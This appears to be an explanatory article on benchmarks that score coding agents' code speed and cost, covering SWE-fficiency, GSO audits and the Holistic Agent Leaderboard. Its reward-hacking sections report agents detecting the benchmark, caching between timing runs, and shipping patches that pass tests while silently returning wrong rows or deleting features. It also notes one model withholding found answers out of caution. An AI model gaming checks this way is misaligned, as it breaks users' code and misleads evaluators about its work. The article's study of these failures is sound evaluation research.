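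These studies don't cover cases where an agent accidentally slows a program down while making an unrelated change, such as adding a button or fixing a date format. Benchmarks such as SWE-fficiency and GSO don't either, because their tasks are to speed code up. Rua and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-written Android apps contain ten times as many performance anti-patterns, or coding habits that may slow a program down, as human-written apps of the same size. But anti-patterns don't always cause a slowdown. When Li and colleagues checked 50 warnings from automatic code checkers, only 23 corresponded to a real regression.

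### The choice of human baseline

Whether AI-written code appears slower than human code depends heavily on which human code researchers choose for comparison. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), which reviews efficiency benchmarks, notes that they compare AI-written code with a fast human solution for each task. The AI-written code is usually less efficient than that solution. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis code, the human reference scored 86.6% for the efficiency of its correct programs and the best of 16 models scored 73.6%.

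*EvoCodeBench* (2026) instead compares models with everyone who submitted a solution to the same problem, and finds that the leading models' accepted programs often run faster than most human submissions. The two results are compatible, since a model's code can be faster than a typical programmer's and slower than an expert's. Neither group is a good substitute for employees who change a large program under time pressure.

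Studies of energy use have the same gap. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 18 studies, nine of which don't directly compare AI-written code with human-written code. In eight of the other nine, AI-written code did not outperform the human baseline, and the last had mixed results.

For a fair comparison, researchers could give professional programmers and agents the same ordinary changes to make in the same projects, without mentioning speed, and run both versions on realistic workloads. None of these studies does that. An easier option would be to repeat an older study with agents. Qi and colleagues cite 2017 work by Chen and Shang, who found that 19.6% of the changes to Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, and 67.4% of those to RxJava, a programming library, introduced at least one significant performance regression. These changes predate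 coding agents, so humans often introduce regressions too. Because the rates differ so much between projects, researchers would have to compare agents and humans within the same project.

A team can test its own code without waiting for this research. With 5% noise, the formula requires only two runs of each version to detect a 14% slowdown, though ten would be a sensible minimum in practice. Choosing a realistic workload and finding time to run it are harder. In PerfArena, checking and measuring the LeetCode programs took 246 hours, about six times as long as the models took to write them.

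## SWE-fficiency and GSO: scoring agents on the speed of their code

PerfArena mostly times short programs that a model writes from scratch. In an existing project, a programmer has to find the slow function before fixing it, and it may be several layers deep in other people's code. SWE-fficiency and GSO test this kind of work. Both benchmarks give an agent a whole codebase and a script that runs slowly on it, and the agent has to change the codebase so that the script runs faster. The score depends on how the agent's version compares with the reference patch, the change a human expert made to the same code.

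### How SWE-fficiency builds its tasks

Ma and colleagues collected pull requests from nine Python projects for scientific computing and data analysis, including NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers, and pandas, which handles tables. They kept those that mentioned performance and left the project's tests unchanged. SWE-bench includes only changes that altered the tests, so it shares no tasks with SWE-fficiency. A change that leaves the tests alone is less likely to add new behaviour. If it adds none, the agent only has to make correct code faster.

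The researchers next kept only pull requests with existing tests that run the code the expert changed. The remaining tasks have about 54,000 such tests on average. They then hand-wrote a workload for each task, a script of about 25 lines that ran measurably faster after the expert's change. Finally, they timed the code before and after that change and kept the 498 tasks where the time saved was more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements.

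Each task checks correctness and speed separately because unit tests finish too quickly to measure speed. The project's own tests determine whether the agent's patch is correct, and the workload determines how fast it is. The agent is given the workload but has to find the relevant tests itself, as an engineer would in an unfamiliar project.

Writing a good workload proved hard to automate. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small 2025 model, the expert's patch and the relevant files, and asked it to write one. In 47% of cases, its workload showed no significant speedup from the patch, though the researchers knew the patch made the code faster. A newer model would probably do better, but a team that lets an agent write its own performance test should check that the test detects a known slowdown.

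### The speedup ratio

A patch's speedup is the workload's runtime before the patch divided by its runtime after. SWE-fficiency's score for one task, the speedup ratio, is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's.

Suppose a workload takes 60 seconds. The expert's version takes 12 seconds, a speedup of 5, and the agent's takes 50 seconds, a speedup of 1.2. The agent's score is

1.2/5 = 0.24.

The original 60 seconds cancels out, so the ratio equals the expert's time divided by the agent's, or 12/50. A score of 1 means the agent matched the expert, and a higher score means its code ran faster than the expert's. Ma and colleagues chose a ratio over a pass rate partly because it can still distinguish agents after most of them have caught up with the experts.

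If a patch fails the tests, the agent gets the score for changing nothing, which is 1/5 = 0.2 in this example. The agent that saved ten seconds scored only slightly higher. A correct patch that slowed the workload to 75 seconds would score 12/75 = 0.16, less than a wrong one. There is a case for this ranking, because a company's tests would stop the wrong patch, whereas the slow one would pass and go into use.

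### The harmonic mean and its floor

To combine the ratios r₁, r₂, …, r_N of N tasks into one score, Ma and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

N/(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N).

Each term 1/r is the agent's time divided by the expert's. The formula averages these ratios and takes the reciprocal, so a score of 0.25 means the agent's code took, on average, four times as long as the expert's. If the expert's code took the same time on every workload, the harmonic mean would equal the expert's total time divided by the agent's.

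The harmonic mean is far more sensitive to one bad result than an ordinary average is. The table shows both for an agent that matches the expert on nine of ten tasks.

| Ratio on the tenth task | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

An agent can get a very low ratio without slowing anything down. The largest expert speedup in SWE-fficiency is about 249,000-fold, so an agent that leaves that code unchanged has a ratio of about 0.000004. That one task would add about 249,000 to the sum in the formula, while a task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1. To limit this effect, Ma and colleagues count any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001, so no task adds more than 1,000.

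Even with the floor, one task can greatly lower the overall score. An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets the floor score on the last one scores 498/1,497, or 0.33, overall.

### Results from late 2025

Ma and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025. Each made one attempt at every task, with a limit of three hours and 100 actions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.225. The table shows what happened to the patches from six of the models.

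| Model | Score | Failed tests | Correct but slower than before | Faster, but behind the expert | Faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 19% | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |

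The paper gives GPT-5 mini a score of 0.019 in its text and 0.039 in its results table. Either score puts the model near the bottom of the ranking, although it resolved 62.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half the tasks but still scored 0.148, because it fell far behind on some of the others. These scores therefore don't show that agents typically reached less than a quarter of the expert's speedup.

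Ma and colleagues found that agents often changed the wrong code. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. When agents fell short of the expert's speedup, they had typically stopped after only 30 to 50 of their 100 actions, which suggests they settled for the first speedup they could measure.

Many patches added shortcuts that helped only in special cases. In one pandas task, the expert removed a slow data conversion and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast route for columns with no missing values, which made the workload only 2.3 times faster, or about 0.11 of the expert's speedup. Some agents stored results between timing runs or wrote code that detected when it was running inside the benchmark. The researchers added checks that reject such patches.

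Agents also tended to add caches that persist after a function returns. A cache that never deletes anything can speed up a short workload but fill a server's memory after a month. SWE-fficiency would record only the speedup, since it doesn't score memory use. Ma and colleagues list memory among the things a future version could measure.

### GSO and the 95% threshold

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) took a more automated approach in *GSO*, using a language model to find past changes that improved performance in popular open-source projects and to write performance tests for them. They ran the tests before and after each change, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 102 tasks from 10 codebases. About 60% of the tasks require changes outside Python, in faster but less forgiving languages such as C. The original expert-written changes average 108 lines.

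In GSO, the agent receives one performance test as its specification, but the scoring program runs all the tests for that task. The agent succeeds if its code gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. If the expert's version takes 12 seconds, the agent's must finish within about 12.6 seconds. A version that takes 13 seconds fails, as does one that still takes the original 60. On SWE-fficiency, the 13-second version would score 0.92 (12 divided by 13).

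GSO's main score, Opt@1, is the percentage of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds. In the original paper, the best model, Claude 4, scored under 5%. It wrote correct code on 70% of the tasks, so a functional test would have passed most of the patches that missed the speed target.

OpenAI's o4-mini did better with several short attempts than with one long attempt using the same total number of steps. At least one of eight 50-step attempts succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, while a single 400-step attempt succeeded on only 2.0%. Developers can use this approach more easily for speed than for many other goals, because a computer can time all eight patches and pick the fastest correct one. However, the agent may have cheated to produce the fastest patch.

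### Reward hacks that pass the tests

*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025), written by two of GSO's creators, examines how often models gamed the benchmark instead of improving the code. On average, 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks. The correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For OpenAI's o3, that figure was as high as 30%.

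Most of these hacks did not count as successes on GSO because they did not reach 95% of the expert's speed. Between 1% and 5% of attempts were hacks that met both requirements, or one to five tasks out of 102, which was enough to matter when scores were low. After the team deducted detected hacks, o3 fell from second place to sixth.

One hack by Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved Hugging Face Datasets, a library for handling AI training data. The library can fetch a list of rows about 100 times faster if the row numbers are consecutive, because it can take them as one block. The expert's version checks the whole list to confirm that they are, while Claude's checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so its check took the same time however long the list was.

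As Shetty and Jain explain, a request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes Claude's check because its first, middle and last numbers match those of a consecutive list. The library then returns rows 0 to 4, so the user gets row 3 instead of row 7, with no error message. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and random lists almost never pass the check by mistake. But a list could after an ordinary edit. If someone replaces one row at a random position in a block of 1,000 consecutive rows with a row from elsewhere, the list will still pass 99.7% of the time.

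In another task, a Gemini model made a data-validation library faster by deleting code that lets users save certain objects to disk. No test covered saving them. In both cases, the patch scored well on the performance tests even though an ordinary user could later find it broken, so a benchmark that scores speed also needs thorough correctness tests.

### How the hack detector works

Shetty and Jain built a detector that examines a patch after it has passed the correctness and speed tests. The detector sends GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short set of criteria for telling a real improvement from a hack. It does this several times, and each time GPT-5 returns a verdict with reasons. The detector adopts the majority verdict and uses the share of verdicts that agree with it as a measure of confidence.

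Repeating the question helps if the errors are independent. If each verdict has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But the verdicts come from the same model, which may misjudge a patch in the same way every time. GPT-5 also judges patches that GPT-5 wrote, and the post does not report whether it is more lenient with those.

The researchers refined the detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged. This helps find false positives but not missed hacks, because it doesn't require anyone to review the unflagged patches. The true rate of hacks could therefore be higher than reported.

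Shetty and Jain acknowledge that the boundary between a hack and a legitimate optimisation is also unclear in places. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for one number format by storing the answers for all 65,536 possible inputs in a table. Engineers use such tables legitimately, but Shetty and Jain called this one a hack because it replaced NumPy's public function with a substitute that was faster only for the case some tests used, and that dropped other normal behaviour of the function.

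### Replaying the experts' patches

Both benchmarks depend on the reference patch being reliably faster than the original code. Chen, Sun and colleagues checked this for SWE-fficiency, GSO and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026). SWE-Perf has 140 tasks and uses the projects' own unit tests to measure both speed and correctness. The researchers ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

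| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch produced a usable result in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster than the original in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference patch met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because each benchmark has a different rule for accepting a task. GSO normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test. A reference patch that reaches only 1.19 on a single test on one machine fails the audit, even if it is always faster than the original code. Most of GSO's 63 failing patches were still faster than the original code every time, since 91 of the reference patches were faster in all twelve replays.

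Requiring a patch to meet the rule in all twelve replays is also demanding. If the replays were independent, a patch that met the rule 95% of the time would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have excluded usable tasks.

SWE-Perf has a more basic problem because its improvements were too small to measure reliably. Its median reference patch had a statistically supported improvement of only 0.03%, while results typically varied by 1.4 percentage points between replays. The machines were no noisier than they were for the other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWE-Perf's reliance on unit tests is a likely cause of the problem. This supports Ma and colleagues' decision to write separate workloads, which typically ran in less than half the original time after the expert's change.

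### Ten tasks that decide the ranking

The audit also examined how much each task contributes to a SWE-fficiency score. Across eight submissions, each an agent built on a different model, the ten worst tasks (2% of the benchmark) accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the harmonic mean.

One task accounted for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum. The model's ratio on that task was 0.00134, and the reciprocal adds about 746 to a total of 2,213. If the model had matched the expert on that task and its other results had stayed the same, its score would have risen from 0.225 to 0.34.

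Chen and colleagues tested how much the floor matters by raising it from 0.001 to 0.5, so that the worst possible result counts only twice as much as matching the expert. The table compares the two scores for five of the submissions.

| Model | Official score | Score with a floor of 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 212 |
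| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 | 235 |

Claude Opus 4.6's official score is lower than Opus 4.5's, but it beat the expert on 46 more tasks than Opus 4.5 did and has a higher median ratio. With the higher floor, it moves from third place to first.

Neither floor is right for every purpose. A high floor hides the slowdowns most likely to matter at scale, because it treats a function a thousand times too slow the same as one twice as slow. In a company's data centre, the first function could account for most of the bill. But on SWE-fficiency, a very low ratio often means that the agent missed a huge improvement in code that was already slow, not that it made the code slower. A user choosing an agent for routine work would learn more from the median ratio,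 and a user worried about rare but severe slowdowns could read the ten worst patches.

The ranking of the submissions also depends on the benchmark. GSO and SWE-fficiency order 9 of the 28 pairs among the eight submissions differently. GPT-5 is second on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO, which gives no credit for coming close to the expert's speed. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of pairs ordered differently fell to six, so the scoring rules explain some of the difference and the tasks the rest.

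### The best of ten submissions

Chen and colleagues then looked at ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with reliable reference patches, to find how many tasks no submission had solved. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, or 85%, leaving 66 unsolved.

The 85% figure describes the agents' combined results, not any single agent's. Even GPT-5.2, which beat the expert on the most SWE-fficiency tasks in the audit, did so on only 52% of them. Ten agents that each succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks would together cover 85% if their successes were independent. The real agents succeeded more often than that, and their successes overlapped a great deal.

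A team that wanted the combined result would have to run and pay for all ten agents, then time and review ten patches per task. Choosing the fastest patch would also favour reward hacks that the tests miss. The audit counts a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, so some of the 384 successes could be hacks.

The figure is more useful as a warning about the benchmarks. On the other 66 tasks, every best patch was correct and all but one made the code faster. The median best patch reached 85% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. Because the best patches already come so close to the expert's speedup, the benchmarks will need harder targets to separate future agents.

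### Scores since then

The best GSO score grew about ninefold in a little over a year after the first paper. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%, according to a winter update from GSO (2025). In the July 2026 results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at 44.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 on a high setting at 42.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%.

Some figures on that page are too high to compare with official ones, apparently because the averages leave out tasks without a recorded result. GPT-5.2 scores 32.2% there, which matches 28 successes out of 87 tasks, and 27.5% in the audit, which matches 28 out of 102. The 42.4% for Opus 4.6 may be slightly too high for the same reason, but the scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 match 45 and 41 successes out of all 102 tasks. All of these are Opt@1 scores, which GSO's leaderboard lists separately from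 its hack-adjusted scores.

On SWE-fficiency, Claude Opus 4.5 still led the eight submissions in the audit on April 30, 2026, with the same score of 0.225. None of these rankings includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so they understate what agents can do now.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers more recent tests by METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Given this and the rise in GSO scores, the 2025 result of under 5% is poor evidence that agents can't write fast code.

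In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study used only one task, and because people did part of the work, it does not measure what either model would achieve alone.

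METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic.

### Trade-offs between workloads

A patch can speed up one use of a program and slow down another. Suppose an agent changes a function that processes tables so that a large table takes 2 seconds instead of 10. But the new method requires setup, so a small table takes 70 microseconds instead of 20. A benchmark that times only the large table would record a fivefold speedup.

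If a service processes 200,000 small tables for every large one, the patch raises the total time from 14 seconds to 16, and the product cost rises too. Both versions would pass a functional test, and both would pass a performance test that used only large tables.

FormulaCode, a 2026 benchmark by Sehgal, Hou and colleagues for optimising large codebases, addresses this by measuring each change on many workloads. If those workloads include the small tables, the results show both the slowdown and the speedup, and a developer can decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

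GSO also runs several performance tests per task, and the way it averages them affects whether such a slowdown shows. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean, a common way to average speedups, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.1, or 10, which looks like a large improvement. The harmonic mean is 0.2, which reflects the slowdown, so GSO uses it instead.

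For the patch with the tables, the geometric mean of the two speedups is about 1.2 and the harmonic mean about 0.54. Neither predicts the 14% increase in the service's total time, which also depends on how often each kind of table occurs. Testing on many workloads can reveal a trade-off, but developers need usage data from the real service to determine whether the patch saves money.

### Speed on request

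Agents in these benchmarks are told that speed is the goal. The instructions for GSO, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, ask the agent to make a script run faster, to time it before and after the change, and to avoid tuning the code to that script's specific inputs. The agent also receives the slow script. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers often have to find the slow part first, using measurements of a running service.

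Most requests to programmers don't mention speed. When a manager asks for a page that lists duplicate customers, the agent has to realize on its own that the page must handle a million records. An agent could beat the experts on every SWE-fficiency task and still write a page that compares every pair of records, because nothing in the request prompted it to measure the page's speed. Ma and colleagues deliberately left out changes that add features, so their scores don't measure how often this happens.

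Researchers could reuse parts of the benchmarks to compare how agents' patches and human fixes affect the speed of code. SWE-bench and SWE-fficiency both include tasks from projects such as SymPy and scikit-learn. A researcher could take patches that agents wrote for ordinary SWE-bench issues, run SWE-fficiency workloads before and after applying each one, and do the same with the human fixes. The workloads would need to run the changed code, and some would need adapting to a different version of the project.

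## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: reporting cost beside accuracy

SWE-fficiency and GSO measure how fast an agent's code runs, but not how much it cost to run the agent that wrote it. That cost is easier to record because model providers charge by the token. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing agents on both accuracy and cost, after finding that one elaborate coding agent cost 55 times as much as a simple method and solved fewer problems.

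### Simple retries against elaborate agents

The researchers retested three published agents, LATS, LDB and Reflexion, on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems and compared them with much simpler methods. LATS, the most expensive of the three agents, explores several alternative programs and has the model reflect on why they failed. In one of the simpler methods, called warming, GPT-4 writes a program and tries again if the program fails the example tests in the problem description, for up to five attempts. Later attempts use a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random. Another method, escalation, starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

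| Method | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB's lead over warming is far smaller than the variation between runs. The papers that introduced the three agents did not report cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of none that had compared its agent with simple retries. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan first argued for cost comparisons in a blog post, *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*.

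Retries can raise accuracy without any improvement in the agent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3, ten attempts give 97%. Anyone who has tests to recognise a correct program can therefore raise their score by paying for more attempts, and a ranking by accuracy alone rewards them for it.

The models in this experiment are old, and the problems are easy. Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may help more on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

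In another experiment, tuning a GPT-3.5 agent to answer questions with a shorter prompt had a one-time cost of $2.71. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the cost of 100 questions fell from $0.38 to $0.17. Including tuning, the 200 test questions cost about $3.06 with the tuned agent and $0.80 with the original. Over a million questions, the tuned agent would cost about $1,740 and the original $3,840. A short test that includes the cost of tuning would therefore favour the original agent, even though it costs more at scale.

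### How HAL counts dollars and tokens

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) applies the 2024 proposal to nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) ran nine models on these benchmarks with various scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control programs that turn a model into an agent). The 21,730 runs, each of one agent on one task, cost about $40,000.

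A logging tool records each model call, its token counts and the task it belongs to. HAL multiplies the input and output token counts by the provider's prices and adds the results. Its main analysis used the prices of September 24, 2025, when GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A GPT-5 run with 400,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $0.50 + $0.10 = $0.60.

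This total covers only the model, not the machines that agents work on, which HAL's software rents and shuts down. If the DN42 agent had run on HAL, the reported cost would have included its tokens but not the machines behind its $6,531 bill.

### Drawing the cost–accuracy frontier

The cost–accuracy frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on both cost and accuracy. HAL plots each agent's cost on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis, and joins the frontier's points with straight lines. The table shows some results from HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, which covers 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

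| Model and scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost | On HAL's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SWE-Agent | 24% | $4.72 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 High, HAL Generalist | 44% | $65.31 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Medium, SWE-Agent | 46% | $162.93 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 High, SWE-Agent | 72% | $463.90 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-Agent | 61% | $1,351.35 | No |

No single agent beats GPT-5 on both measures, but a mixture of two agents does. Suppose a user sends each task to agent A with probability p and otherwise to agent B. If their costs are c_A and c_B and their accuracies a_A and a_B, the mixture has an expected

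cost of pc_A + (1 − p)c_B and accuracy of pa_A + (1 − p)a_B.

As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line from B to A, so a user can reach any point on the line. Sending 24.5% of tasks to Sonnet and the rest to Haiku costs about $163, the same as GPT-5, and solves about 51% of them, compared with GPT-5's 46%. HAL therefore leaves GPT-5 off the frontier. But a difference of five percentage points could easily arise by chance on 50 tasks, so another run could put GPT-5 on the frontier.

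HAL also includes the point with zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose not to use an agent. Gemini has the lowest cost per solved task, at $0.39, so the line from that point to Gemini is the steepest. Each extra solved task costs about $6 when moving from Gemini to Haiku, and about $28 when moving from Haiku to Sonnet.

The frontier doesn't tell a user which of its agents to choose. Gemini 2.0 Flash is on it despite failing three-quarters of these tasks.

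### What HAL found

The most expensive model run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared most often, on seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and a low-effort setting of o4-mini on four each.

On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% at a cost of $385, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)*. OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15, according to the leaderboard's home page, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Opus's low score is partly due to caution. The instructions for AssistantBench are not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the necessary information.

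More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. This is close to what chance would produce if the setting had no effect, so it isn't evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy.

Most of HAL's results are each based on a single run, but Claude Opus 4.1 ran twice with SWE-Agent on the 50 SWE-bench tasks. One run solved 54% for $1,790 and the other solved 68% for $913. The home page lists this agent at 68% and $1,351, which are the better run's accuracy and the average cost of both runs.

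On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5, which scored 30%. The first version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a score of 27% for o4-mini, while the conference version (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 30%. At either score, o4-mini looks attractive because it costs so much less.

HAL's team has since paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for its methods than for advice on current models.

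### Why the token frontier differs

Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but for dollars in only one. It can use fewer tokens than GPT-5 and still cost more, because each of its tokens costs about ten times as much. For example, if Opus solves a task with 200,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and GPT-5 needs twice as many of each, Opus costs $3.38 and GPT-5 costs $0.60 at HAL's prices.

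The same thing happens with newer models. In Vals AI's results for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol used a third fewer tokens per task than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost more than 11 times as much. Buyers care about the dollar cost, but token counts are useful to researchers because they don't change when a provider changes its prices, although different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

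### Is Claude Opus 5 worth the extra money?

On Vals AI's table of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks at an average cost of $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 482 at $0.10. The cost per solved task is the total bill, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. The table lists this figure for the models on the frontier, and the cost of each extra success compared with the row above.

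| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task | Cost per extra solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 444 | $5 | $0.01 | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 460 | $10 | $0.02 | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 482 | $50 | $0.10 | $1.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 485 | $645 | $1.33 | $198 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, with 93.0% accuracy at $0.04, is so close to the line that whether it belongs there depends on how the listed prices were rounded. The table also omits time, which varied widely: GLM 5.3 Flash took over an hour per task on average, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took four minutes.

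Opus costs only $1.33 per solved task, which looks cheap next to an engineer's wages. But the choice between the two models depends on the last column. Let F be the cost of a failed task, such as the time an engineer needs to finish it. With accuracy a and price c, the expected cost per task is

c + (1 − a)F.

For Opus this is 1.29 + 0.03F and for DeepSeek 0.10 + 0.036F. The two are equal when F is about $198. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, Opus is cheaper overall when a failure takes more than about two hours to repair. A wrong payment or a corrupted database could easily cost more than $198, while a failed change to a button's colour probably wouldn't.

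This assumes that the three-task difference is real. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, almost twice the measured difference of 0.6. DeepSeek solved all 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, while Opus solved 90% of them, so this table gives a user with mostly difficult tasks no reason to pay more for Opus.

Escalation is cheaper still if a user can recognise failures. DeepSeek failed 18 tasks, and retrying them with Opus would add about $23, or somewhat more if those tasks are unusually long. Opus failed 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least three of DeepSeek's 18. The combination would therefore solve at least 485 tasks for about $73, compared with $645 for Opus alone. In real work, though, users don't have the benchmark's hidden tests, and a reviewer may miss some failures.

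Saturated scores also make good models look more alike than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by 2.8 percentage points. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Sol leads by 14.5 points (34.7% to 20.2%) on a harder benchmark that also judges code quality. Each extra success from Sol costs about $14 on the first benchmark and about $1 on the second, although the second figure counts only output tokens.

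### Prices change

OpenAI has cut o3's price by 80% since its release, so a frontier drawn at the old prices could mislead a buyer. Kapoor and colleagues recognised this problem in 2024. They accepted that dollars are a poor unit for scientific comparisons between models, but argued that buyers need dollar figures and that substitutes such as model size can mislead.

Better reporting can almost completely fix this. If a benchmark publishes input and output tokens separately, anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. HAL's site lets readers enter new prices and updates the results.

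Many benchmarks still don't publish enough data to compare the total costs of agents. Ehrenberg gives only the cost of output tokens, which ranges from $0.99 to $2.98 a task for three models with the same 34.7% score. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens account for most of the cost of coding agents even with caching, so the ratio between the models' total costs could be quite different.

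*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested 124 agent configurations on office tasks, and its main results give the number of steps but not tokens or dollars. Letting agents search for tools, instead of showing them every tool at once, typically added about five steps and one percentage point of accuracy. But a list of well over a hundred tools takes up tokens, so the runs with search may have been cheaper despite the extra steps.

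### Averages hide runaway runs

As with the looping agents, a few long runs can account for much of the average cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task.

Researchers sometimes exclude the long runs that matter for measuring cost at scale. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated their HumanEval experiment with older models, LATS was still running on one problem after five hours. They marked the problem as failed and left its time and cost out of the totals.

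Arena, a site that ranks models on users' real tasks, draws its frontier at three levels of cost (the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles), which shows that a model that is cheap on a typical task can be expensive on long ones. However, Arena counts at most the first three tasks of a session, because later tasks cost more as the history grows. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out the higher cost of later tasks, which users still pay.

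*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a separate measure, resource consistency, for how much cost varies between repeated runs. Benchmarks could also publish the cost of every run. HAL already shares its full logs, so other researchers can calculate these costs.

The average cost also depends on how difficult the tasks are. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, in which the cost per correct answer rose by 534% from the easiest level to the hardest. Publishing costs by difficulty would help a buyer whose tasks are harder than the benchmark's.

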